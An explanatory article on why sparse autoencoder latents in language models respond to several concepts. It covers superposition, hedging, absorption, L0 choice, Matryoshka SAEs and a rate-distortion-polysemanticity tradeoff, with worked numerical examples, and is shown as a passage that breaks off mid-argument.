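# Why one sparse autoencoder latent responds to several concepts: sports tournaments, Quidditch and other overlaps

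## What a sparse autoencoder latent is and how it comes to fire

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into pieces a person can understand. Each piece comes from one unit of the SAE, called a latent. An SAE may have sixteen thousand latents or a million, but only a small fraction are active on any one word. Researchers hope that each latent stands for a single concept, such as a city or a programming language, and they give it a short label, often written by a language model.

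A latent's label may describe only some of what makes it fire. A latent labelled "sports tournaments" might also fire on Quidditch, the broomstick game in the Harry Potter novels, or on a passage about spells that mentions no game. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, disagree about why such overlaps occur and whether they are a fault. Much of the disagreement stems from how a latent fires, which can be described in a few lines of algebra.

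### Concepts as directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector, which later layers take as input. Where a layer applies a non-linear function to each coordinate of a vector separately, researchers call the coordinates neurons. Some neurons in image models match a single recognisable pattern, but this seems to be rare in language models, where many neurons respond to several concepts with no evident connection. This behaviour is called polysemanticity. A unit that responds to only one concept is monosemantic. Both terms also apply to SAE latents.

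Concepts may instead correspond to directions that cut across many coordinates at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out this idea in the form most later work uses. Each concept $j$ has a direction $w_j$ in the space of activations, and the activation vector is a sum

$$x = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots$$

where $a_j$ is the strength with which concept $j$ is present. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen".

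A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably deals with many more concepts than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen in very small networks trained on artificial data. Each network compresses a list of concept strengths into fewer numbers and is trained to recover the list from them, passing its output through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

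The smallest case has two concepts and one dimension. Suppose the network stores the first concept as $+1$ and the second as $-1$. If only the first is present, at strength 1, the stored number is 1. Reading it back gives 1 for the first concept and $-1$ for the second, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the recovery is exact. If both are present at strength 1, they cancel, the stored number is 0, and the network loses both. If each concept appears on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, this collision happens on only 0.25% of inputs, a small loss for fitting two concepts into one dimension. When concepts are present most of the time, collisions are frequent, and in that case the trained networks used their dimensions for the most important concepts and dropped the rest.

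With more than one dimension, the losses are milder. Elhage and colleagues found that five equally important, rare concepts in two dimensions settle into a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of about 0.31, so a concept present at strength 1 also looks like each of its neighbours present at strength 0.31, a false signal called interference. The trained networks learned a slightly negative bias, a constant added before the ReLU, which cuts off some of this interference. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this geometry carries over to real language models.

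Polysemanticity is an observation about what a unit responds to, and superposition is one explanation of it. Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. A network with ten concepts and a thousand neurons does not need superposition, yet many of its neurons could be polysemantic if each concept's direction combined many neurons. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) calls superposition a hypothesised cause of polysemanticity.

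In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, criticized the hypothesis, arguing that the field had misread the classic evidence for it, including an image-model neuron that fires on both cat faces and car fronts. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes him as blaming "several ordinary, mostly fixable issues" for the polysemanticity of early models. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The dispute is about a model's own neurons, so it bears only indirectly on SAE latents, though researchers must also decide how loosely to define "one meaning" for latents.

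### The encoder, the threshold and the decoder

If concepts are directions, and there are too many of them to line up with the coordinates, reading a model requires a way to find those directions. SAEs are an attempt to provide one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract many readable units from a one-layer language model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope*, and a 2025 successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters. Earlier papers mostly use "feature" for both the SAE's unit and the concept inside the model. Lieberum and colleagues called the unit a "latent" to distinguish it from the concept, which makes it easier to discuss whether the two coincide.

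Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries, and let the SAE have $M$ latents, with $M$ much larger than $n$. The SAE does two things to $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per latent, and row $i$ is that latent's encoder direction, $e_i$. Multiplying it by $x$ gives the dot product $e_i \cdot x$, which is large when $x$ has a large component along $e_i$. Adding the latent's bias $b_i$, its entry in $b_{\text{enc}}$, gives the pre-activation

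$$\pi_i(x) = e_i \cdot x + b_i.$$

The activation function $\sigma$ then either sets the pre-activation to zero or lets it through, to give the latent's value $f_i$. A latent fires, or is active, when $f_i > 0$. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), for example, uses this definition.

The second line is the decoder, which computes $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of $x$. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction $d_i$ of latent $i$, and a latent with value $f_i$ adds $f_i d_i$ to $\hat{x}$. The decoder also adds a constant vector, $b_{\text{dec}}$. The $M$ decoder directions make up the dictionary, and $M$ is called its width. The Gemma Scope dictionaries range from 16,384 latents to about a million.

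Much depends on $\sigma$. Early SAEs used the plain ReLU, and Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, explain what is wrong with it. A latent's pre-activation is often a little above zero even when its concept is absent, and a ReLU lets all those false positives through. Lowering the bias silences them, but it also subtracts the same amount from every genuine firing, so that the SAE systematically underestimates how strongly the concept is present. Their remedy is the JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i > 0$:

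$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Values above the threshold pass through unchanged. Another option, TopK, keeps only the $K$ largest pre-activations on each token. Under TopK, a latent with a high pre-activation still doesn't fire if at least $K$ other latents have higher ones, so whether it fires depends partly on the other latents in the dictionary.

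Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss as small as possible. For the Gemma Scope SAEs the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0 .$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the number of active latents multiplied by $\lambda$. The average number of active latents per token is the SAE's L0, and a low L0 means a sparse code. Earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the latents' values (the L1 penalty) instead of their number. That is easier to optimise, but it penalises large values as well as numerous ones, which harms the reconstruction. Training also keeps every decoder direction at length one. This is necessary under an L1 penalty because training could otherwise lower the penalty by scaling the encoder down and the decoder up to match, without improving the reconstruction or making the code sparser.

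How does a latent's threshold end up where it does? Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked out how the expected loss changes as the threshold moves:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[\, I_i(x) \mid \pi_i(x) = \theta_i \,\big] - \lambda \Big)\, p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i(x) = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}).$$

Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often the pre-activation falls right at the threshold, and $I_i(x)$ is the extra squared error from leaving the latent out on such a borderline input. The expression is zero when the average of $I_i$ equals $\lambda$. So the threshold settles where firing on a borderline input reduces the reconstruction error, on average, by as much as it increases the sparsity penalty.

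Roughly speaking, a latent fires on a text when firing improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the sparsity penalty. No term in the loss refers to concepts, and none adds a penalty when a latent covers two of them. After training, a person or a language model labels the latent by looking at some of the texts on which it fires and trying to describe what they have in common.

Lieberum and colleagues start training with each latent's encoder and decoder directions aligned, then allow them to diverge. A latent can therefore respond to one direction and write a different one. The example below ignores this difference.

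### Two latents that both fire on Quidditch

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Let $t$ be a direction for organised competition and $q$ a direction for wizarding, both of length one and perpendicular to each other. A report of a tennis final has the activation $3t$. A report of a Quidditch match has the activation $t + 3q$, with some competition and a lot of wizarding. A passage in which someone casts a spell has the activation $2q$.

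Two example latents use a plain ReLU. The mixed latent has $0.8t + 0.6q$ as both its encoder and its decoder direction, and a bias of $-1$. The broad latent has $t$ for both directions and a bias of $-0.5$. On the Quidditch match, the mixed latent's value is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 3 - 1 = 1.6$. The other values are calculated the same way.

| Text | Activation | Mixed latent | Broad latent |
|---|---|---|---|
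| Tennis final | $3t$ | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Quidditch match | $t + 3q$ | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Spell | $2q$ | 0.2 | 0 |

Both latents fire on tennis and on Quidditch. Anyone who labelled them from ordinary sports reports would call either one "sports tournaments" and be equally surprised to see it fire on a Quidditch match. But they fire on the match for different reasons. The broad latent fires because the match is an organised competition. The mixed latent receives 2.6 before the bias, of which 1.8 comes from wizarding, and it would fire on that alone. Of the three texts, the spell is the only one on which just one of the latents fires. The latents also differ in how strongly they fire, but this is harder to interpret because in a real model nobody knows beforehand how much competition an activation contains.

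This example has no superposition, because there are two dimensions for the two concepts and their directions, $t$ and $q$, are perpendicular. The mixed latent is still polysemantic because the SAE mixes two concepts that the model keeps completely separate.

However, the mixed latent's value on the spell is only 0.2. With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.3, it would not fire on the spell, and it would fire on the same texts as the broad latent. It would take a passage with more wizarding in it, such as $3q$, to get a response (of 0.8). The test can also err in the other direction. If the model used superposition, and $t$ and $q$ had a cosine of 0.3, the broad latent would have a value of $2 \times 0.3 - 0.5 = 0.1$ on the spell and would fire through interference alone. Whether a latent responds faintly to a spell or not at all is therefore only weak evidence about whether it is mixed.

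It is also debatable which of the two latents is polysemantic. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines polysemanticity as association with multiple unrelated concepts, and takes monosemanticity to require that no two concepts share a unit. The mixed latent fails that requirement. The broad latent responds to a single direction, but it also fails if the list of concepts has separate entries for tennis and Quidditch.

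*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) runs into the same problem when it matches latents to annotated attributes. For each attribute, it picks the latent with the best F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the latent's firings that fall on the attribute) with recall (the share of the attribute's occurrences on which the latent fires). The same latent can be picked for several attributes. If each attribute is matched to only one latent, a latent picked more than once looks polysemantic. If an attribute can be matched to several latents together, the latent that "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" share may simply represent yellow. So whether a latent counts as polysemantic depends partly on the list of concepts and the matching rule, both of which the tester chooses before looking at any latent.

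### Where the Quidditch example comes from

One published paper links tournaments with Quidditch, though as a guess. *Machine Unlearning Using Sparse Autoencoders*, by Anirudh Belaguppa Manjunath and Sri Harsha P, describes an attempt to make the model Gemma 2 2B forget Harry Potter by switching off Gemma Scope latents. They used prompts such as "Describe a Quidditch match at Hogwarts" on Neuronpedia, a platform for inspecting SAEs, and chose the latents with the highest activations. At layer 0, the model's first, this gave 439 latents. The label of one, number 14344, is about sports tournaments, and the paper suggests in brackets that Quidditch could trigger it. It also connects a latent for academic staff with Dumbledore, the headmaster in the novels, and a latent for mirrors with the Mirror of Erised.

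The write-up gives no activation value for latent 14344 and does not identify the word that activated it. Its inclusion among the 439 suggests that it fired on at least one of the Harry Potter prompts, but the ordinary word "match" alone might explain that, particularly so early in the model. The Quidditch case is best treated as an illustration of a kind of overlap, not a measured result.

Neuronpedia lists a latent at layer 4 of Gemma 2 2B that the language model gpt-4o-mini labelled "references to sports competitions and tournaments". It fires on 0.252% of tokens. Its SAE has 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 124, so the average latent there fires on roughly 0.76% of tokens, and this one is fairly selective by comparison. Its decoder direction makes output words such as "Olympics" and "playoffs" more likely, although the top word listed is an Arabic one with no obvious connection to sport.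 A second tournament latent on Neuronpedia fires on 0.228% of tokens and makes "tournaments", "played" and "contested" more likely.

Neither page shows any text on which its latent fired, so we can't tell from them whether either latent responds to Quidditch. A latent like the mixed one above writes wizarding into the model every time it fires, so we would expect a few wizarding words among those it favours. None appears in the top ten favoured words for either latent. This is slight evidence against that kind of mixing in these two latents, but not evidence about number 14344.

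### Four explanations of the overlap

Researchers have proposed four explanations for these overlaps. The first is that the dictionary is too small or badly tuned, so training merges concepts that a better dictionary would keep apart. *Feature Hedging* (2025) attributes the merging to squared-error loss, which favours reconstructing several concepts imperfectly over reconstructing one perfectly. The second is that mixed latents are the best solution for the training data, because concepts often occur together and, according to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), purity trades off against sparsity and accurate reconstruction. The third is that the latent has one broad meaning, like the broad latent in the example, and its label is too narrow. The fourth is that there is no fixed list of concepts to find. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*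 (Leask, 2025) supports this view with evidence that latents from large SAEs are often combinations of latents from smaller ones.

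## The view that the dictionary is too small or wrongly tuned

The best evidence that the SAE causes the overlap comes from artificial data. When researchers build the activations themselves, they know every concept and its direction, so they can check each latent against the true concepts. In several such experiments, an SAE with enough latents and the right L0 found the concepts exactly, while one with fewer latents or a lower L0 mixed them. If language models behave the same way, a sports latent that also fires on spells results from the SAE's settings, and better settings would separate the two concepts.

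### Hedging in a narrow dictionary

*Feature Hedging*, by David Chanin, Tomáš Dulka and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, begins with the smallest possible SAE, which has one latent. The data contain two concepts with perpendicular directions, and each concept has strength 1 when present. One latent can't represent both, so ideally it would represent the more common concept and ignore the other.

When the two concepts occurred independently, on 25% and 20% of inputs, the latent represented only the first. The researchers then made the second concept occur only alongside the first, on a fifth of the inputs that contained the first. With this change, the latent's direction included the second concept at about a quarter of the first's weight, in both the encoder and the decoder, an effect the researchers call hedging.

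A small calculation shows why training leads to the mixture. In this example, $t$ is again the direction for competition and $q$ the direction for wizarding. 30% of texts have the activation $t$ (ordinary sport), 10% have $t + q$ (Quidditch), and the rest have neither. A latent with no bias and unit direction $d$ reconstructs an activation $x$ as $(d \cdot x)\,d$, which leaves a squared error of $\lVert x \rVert^2 - (d \cdot x)^2$.

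| Latent's direction | Error on sport | Error on Quidditch | Average over all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| $0.96t + 0.28q$ | 0.078 | 0.462 | 0.070 |

The tilted latent has a small error on every tennis report, but its average error is 30% lower, and no other direction does noticeably better. Squaring the error gives one large miss more weight than several small ones.

A sparsity penalty doesn't help here because wizarding occurs only with competition in this example, so the tilted latent fires on exactly the same texts as the pure one. If the second concept also occurs alone, the tilted latent fires on extra texts, and a strong enough penalty can remove the mixture. In *Feature Hedging*, raising the L1 coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1 removed it. When the two concepts were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second, and a stronger penalty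 made no difference. With a second latent, the SAE recovered both concepts exactly, whether the correlation was positive or negative.

Hedging looks like a better explanation for concepts that often occur together than for sport and wizarding. In the same calculation, when the second concept is rare, the latent's tilt towards it is roughly the number of texts with both concepts divided by the number with the first alone. If one sports text in ten thousand were about Quidditch, a sports latent would tilt towards wizarding by about one part in ten thousand. Apart from Quidditch, sport and spells probably seldom share a passage, which would push a hedging latent away from spells. A dictionary with thousands of latents is more complicated than this calculation.

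The researchers tested for hedging in language models indirectly, because nobody knows the models' true concepts. If an old latent contains part of a missing concept, giving that concept its own latent should remove that part from the old one. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B for 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained for another 250 million. They also trained an unextended copy on the same tokens. To calculate the hedging degree, they took the difference between the old latents' decoder directions in the two versions, measured how much of it lies along the new latents, and subtracted the amount that would lie along 64 random directions.

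The hedging degree was far higher at widths of 4,096 and below than in wider dictionaries, but it never reached zero, even at 65,536 latents, the widest tested. The layer and the L0 affected it much less. Since even extremely wide SAEs seem to miss concepts, and almost every concept correlates with some other, the researchers expect hedging to be normal in SAEs trained on language models.

In one case they added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent fired on references to CSS files, the style sheets of web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link such files. We would expect this from hedging, because style-sheet links are a common kind of "rel" link. But if most of the texts on which the old latent fired were style-sheet links, CSS may have been a legitimate part of its meaning. The hedging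 degree shows that old latents lose something when new ones are added, but it can't show that what they lost was contamination.

### Absorption in a wider dictionary

Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but allows a different fault, called absorption. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four concepts, so the dictionary was wide enough. The SAE found all four concepts when they occurred independently. The researchers then let one concept, the child, occur only when another, the parent, was present. The parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's latent added both concepts' directions to the reconstruction. The sparsity penalty causes this because one active latent can replace two without making the reconstruction worse.

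Quidditch implies sport, so a Quidditch latent could absorb the sport direction in this way. For a Quidditch match with activation $t + 3q$, a clean dictionary would use two latents, one for $t$ and one for $q$. In a dictionary with absorption, the Quidditch latent has decoder direction $(t + 3q)/\sqrt{10}$ and reconstructs the match alone, with a value of about 3.2. The sport latent's decoder direction is still $t$, but its encoder direction has become something like $t - q/3$, which gives 3 on a tennis final and $1 - 1 = 0$ on the match. The list of active latents would then include Quidditch but not sport, although the activation contains both. Switching off the Quidditch latent would also remove the sport component.

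The evidence from language models comes from spelling tasks, where the correct answer is always known. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to labelled examples, to predict the first letter from the word's activation. They then looked for Gemma Scope latents with encoder directions close to the probe's. In an SAE at layer 3 with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 identifies words beginning with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short".

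On that word, latent 1085 fires instead, which responds to variants of "short". Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues switched it off, the model's preference for the letter S fell far more than when they switched off any other latent. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, switching it off had no significant effect, so the model was getting the first letter of "short" from this latent.

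The absorption study provides stronger evidence than the hedging degree, because it compares a latent with known correct labels and then tests the latent's effect on the model. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they examined, hundreds in all, and changing the width or the sparsity did not remove it. But first letters are unusually clearly defined concepts, and it is harder to say how often absorption affects a concept like "sport", which has no agreed boundary.

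If Quidditch counts as a sport, a sports latent that doesn't fire on a Quidditch match is faulty. The only firings that need fixing are those on spells and other text that doesn't involve a game.

### Too few active latents

An SAE can have enough latents and still mix concepts if it is allowed to use too few of them at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this with five concepts, each present on 40% of inputs, so that an average input contained two. The fifth concept was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with five latents and an L0 (average number of active latents) of 2 recovered every concept. When they lowered the L0 to 1.8 and started training from this correct solution, the SAE moved away from it, and the latents for the other four concepts each mixed in some of the fifth. With a negative correlation, those latents included a negative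 amount of the fifth concept, and with no correlation they included none.

Latents may more often contain negative amounts of other concepts than positive ones, because most pairs of subjects have little to do with each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of Harry Potter. Such a latent would be less likely to fire on a text about spells, so this kind of mixing doesn't explain why one latent responds to several concepts. But it would push the model away from Harry Potter whenever the latent fired on a poem.

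In a larger experiment, the researchers used 50 concepts, with 11 present on average. With the L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE they built by hand from the true directions had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. They also prove, for a simplified SAE, that a clean dictionary can't minimise the error when the L0 is too low. Researchers usually compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct at a given L0, which here would have led them to reject the correct dictionary. An L0 of 18, which is too high, also caused mixing but left many latents intact, whereas an L0 of 5 damaged all of them. The damage from a low L0 is also hard to undo. An SAE that started at an L0 of 2 and rose to 11 during training kept many wrong latents, while one that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the right ones.

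Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions as a guide to the right L0 for a language model. The average rises when many latents have taken on pieces of the same concepts, because their directions become more alike. On the artificial data, it was lowest at the true L0. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it pointed to an L0 of about 200 to 250. Sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can recognise a concept from a handful of latents, also gave its best results near that range. Most of the open SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed have an L0 below 100.

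The SAE that contains the layer 4 tournament latent on Neuronpedia has an L0 of about 124. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the best L0 for layer 5 at around 200, so the layer 4 SAE may be too sparse. But their SAE had twice as many latents, and they expect narrower dictionaries to need a lower L0.

One L0 may not suit every concept. The cosine measure sometimes has a long flat minimum, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it more for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. In the first-letter experiments, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest latents at much lower L0s, roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. They scored a single latent on a spelling task, whereas the sparse probes covered more than 100 tasks and, at layer 12, used 16 latents at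 once, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But they do make it risky to conclude from its L0 alone that an SAE is wrongly tuned.

### Matryoshka SAEs and their balanced variant

If narrow dictionaries hedge and wide ones absorb, no choice of width avoids both. This suggests changing the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and train several nested dictionaries at once, like Russian dolls. Apart from an auxiliary term, the loss is

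$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only. For Gemma 2 2B the nested dictionaries had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

If the sport latent is among the first 2,048 and the Quidditch latent comes later, the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activations for a Quidditch match without the Quidditch latent. Its error would rise if the sport latent didn't fire, so training keeps the sport latent firing on Quidditch.

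Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs trained on a small model of children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general latent that still fired on the name.

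They compared their method with BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per token across a batch, instead of the number on each token. Both SAEs in the table have an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of activations explained | 72% | 70% |

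The Matryoshka SAEs also did better than the alternatives when the researchers switched off the latents for one class of texts and checked whether classifiers for other classes still worked. Training them took about 50% longer. Bussmann and colleagues conclude from these results that the faults of large SAEs come from a short-sighted training objective and are not fundamental limitations.

But the inner dictionaries reintroduce hedging. The first 2,048 latents have to work as a narrow SAE, and *Feature Hedging* found the most hedging at such widths. If the smallest dictionary has a latent for sport and none for wizarding, it reduces its error by tilting the sport latent towards wizarding, as in the calculation above. The full dictionary may well have a separate wizarding latent, but the loss still includes the smallest dictionary's error. The absorption rate wouldn't reveal this, because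 it counts the times a latent fails to fire, and hedging with a positively correlated concept tends to make the latent fire more.

In the encoder, hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's latent, while absorption subtracts some. *Feature Hedging* therefore proposes a balanced Matryoshka SAE, which multiplies each nested dictionary's error by a weight. Weights of 1 give an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, and weights of 0 on all but the full dictionary give an ordinary SAE. On artificial data with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary made the two effects nearly cancel. When the children appeared with 2%, 20% and 50% probability, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise, 0.17, left some hedging of the most common child and some absorption of the rarest.

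The researchers also tried this on Gemma 2 2B, with five nested dictionaries of 128 to 32,768 latents. Each dictionary's weight was a fixed fraction of the next larger one's. A fraction of about 0.75, which gives the smallest dictionary a weight of 0.32, beat both an ordinary SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing and on one test of whether ablating a concept leaves others unaffected. It also kept most of the reduction in absorption. A second ablation test, which should measure the same thing, gave better results at higher fractions, and the researchers could not explain the discrepancy. The method also adds another setting to tune, and no single value can be right for every concept.

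*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training doesn't ensure that the same useful latents recur across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Reweighting the reconstruction error

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute the problem instead to the activations that an SAE has to reconstruct. Their theory assumes at least as many latents as concepts, so too few latents can't be the cause. They find that even then, the SAE that best reconstructs the activations fully recovers the concepts only if the concepts are so rare that two almost never occur together.

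In one of their examples, three concepts with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 share two dimensions. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. The activation is therefore $(0.5,\ 0.2)$. The SAE recovers strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second concept, which was the strongest, looks weaker than the first, and the third is missed.

An ordinary loss weights errors in every coordinate of the activation equally. Cui and colleagues give less weight to coordinates in which more concepts interfere. They cannot observe this interference directly in a language model, so they use variance as a stand-in, treating high variance as a sign of less interference. They tested the method on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using an auto-interpretability score. To compute the score, one language model labels a latent from the texts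 on which it fires most strongly, and another uses the label to predict whether the latent will fire on other texts. The ordinary SAEs scored between 71.6% and 79.5%. Reweighting raised the score by 3.8 percentage points on average, with gains from 0.8 to 6.9 depending on the layer. A milder weighting slightly lowered the score on two layers.

On artificial data, the reweighted SAEs reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary ones, so reweighting seems to have little downside. It is less clear that the gain means purer latents, because the labels come from the strongest firings, and a latent that fires strongly on tennis and only faintly on spells could still get a good score.

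Cui and colleagues also conclude that making SAEs wider or sparser can't fully separate concepts under realistic conditions, which is evidence against relying on better settings alone. Their theory ignores biases and sparsity penalties and assumes that concepts occur independently, so it may not describe the SAEs people use. The experiments in which the right settings gave exact recovery are also limited, because their concepts had perpendicular directions and there was no superposition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated one experiment with superposition, using 50 concepts in 40 dimensions, and their cosine measure was still lowest at roughly the true L0. That supports using the measure to choose an L0, but it doesn't establish that each latent at that L0 represented a single concept.

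## The view that mixed latents are the best answer to the training data

When an SAE has too few active latents, a dictionary that mixes concepts can reconstruct activations better than one built from the true directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as a reason to choose a higher L0. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, by Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (May 2026), instead presents a theory in which mixed latents are often the most efficient way to describe the data when concepts occur together. An SAE with pure latents then needs more active latents or reconstructs less accurately, and better training won't remove this tradeoff.

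### Rate, distortion and polysemanticity

The theory borrows two terms from the mathematics of data compression. The rate $R$ is the average number of active latents, which is the same as L0. The distortion $D$ is the average squared error of the reconstruction. Mencattini and colleagues add polysemanticity, $P$, as a third quantity. They calculate it from two tables of cosines, with a row for each latent $r$ and a column for each concept $j$:

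$$C^{\text{enc}}_{rj} = \cos(e_r, w_j), \qquad C^{\text{dec}}_{rj} = \cos(d_r, w_j), \qquad P = g(C^{\text{enc}}) + g(C^{\text{dec}}).$$

$e_r$ and $d_r$ are the latent's encoder and decoder directions, $w_j$ is the concept's direction, and $g$ scores a table by the largest cosine in each row. A latent that points exactly along one concept has a largest cosine of 1 and adds nothing to $P$, while one that joins two perpendicular concepts equally has a largest cosine of 0.71. An SAE is monosemantic when $P$ is zero.

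Their most general theorem concerns $R^*(D_0, P_0)$, the lowest rate that any SAE of a given kind can achieve with distortion of at most $D_0$ and polysemanticity of at most $P_0$. They prove that loosening either limit never raises $R^*$. Similarly, allowing more polysemanticity never raises the lowest distortion achievable at a given rate. The proof is that a looser limit adds SAEs to choose from and removes none, so the best choice can't get worse.

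This theorem needs no assumptions about the data, but it is weak. It would hold for any third quantity, even an irrelevant one, and it doesn't rule out achieving purity without worsening the other two. Mencattini and colleagues' claim that the trade-off is necessary depends on more specific results for a simplified model of the data. In this model the concepts have perpendicular directions of length one, and each is either absent or present at strength 1. The SAE has no biases, and each active latent writes one or more concepts at strength 1. The squared error is then the number of concepts the SAE misses plus the number of absent concepts it writes.

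Consider a monosemantic SAE whose latents fire only when their concepts are present. For each concept in a text, either its latent fires, which adds 1 to the rate, or the SAE misses it, which adds 1 to the error. On average, therefore,

$$D + R = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert c \rVert_0,$$

where the right-hand side is the average number of concepts in a text. A monosemantic SAE can avoid an error only by activating one more latent.

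A joint latent, which adds two concepts to the reconstruction at once, can do better. If a text contains both, this one latent reconstructs them without error. If a text contains only one, the reconstruction has one error whether or not the latent fires, because firing adds the absent concept and not firing leaves out the present one.

### Three concepts and two latents

Mencattini and colleagues work out when a joint latent pays off for three concepts and a dictionary of two latents, both of which may be active at once. One possible code has separate latents for concepts $j$ and $k$ and ignores $i$. Another has a joint latent for $i$ and $j$ and a separate one for $k$. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that a text contains $i$ and $j$ but not $k$, and define the other probabilities in the same way. The code with the joint latent has the lower error when

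$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk}.$$

The table below uses invented probabilities, where $i$ is tournament, $j$ is sport and $k$ is magic. A chess championship would be a tournament without sport, and an article about jogging would be sport without a tournament.

| Concepts in the text | Probability | Error with separate latents for sport and magic | Error with a joint tournament-sport latent and a magic latent |
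|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Sport | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Magic | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Tournament, sport | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| Tournament, magic | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Sport, magic | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over all texts | | 0.28 | 0.17 |

The left-hand side of the inequality is the probability that a text contains both tournament and sport, and the right-hand side is the probability that it contains sport without a tournament. Joining therefore gives a lower error than separate latents for sport and magic when more than half of the texts about sport also involve a tournament. Here the left-hand side is 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22 and the right-hand side is 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11, so joining gives the lower error. If $p_j$ rises to 0.30, the right-hand side becomes 0.31, and joining gives an error of 0.37, against 0.28 for separate latents.

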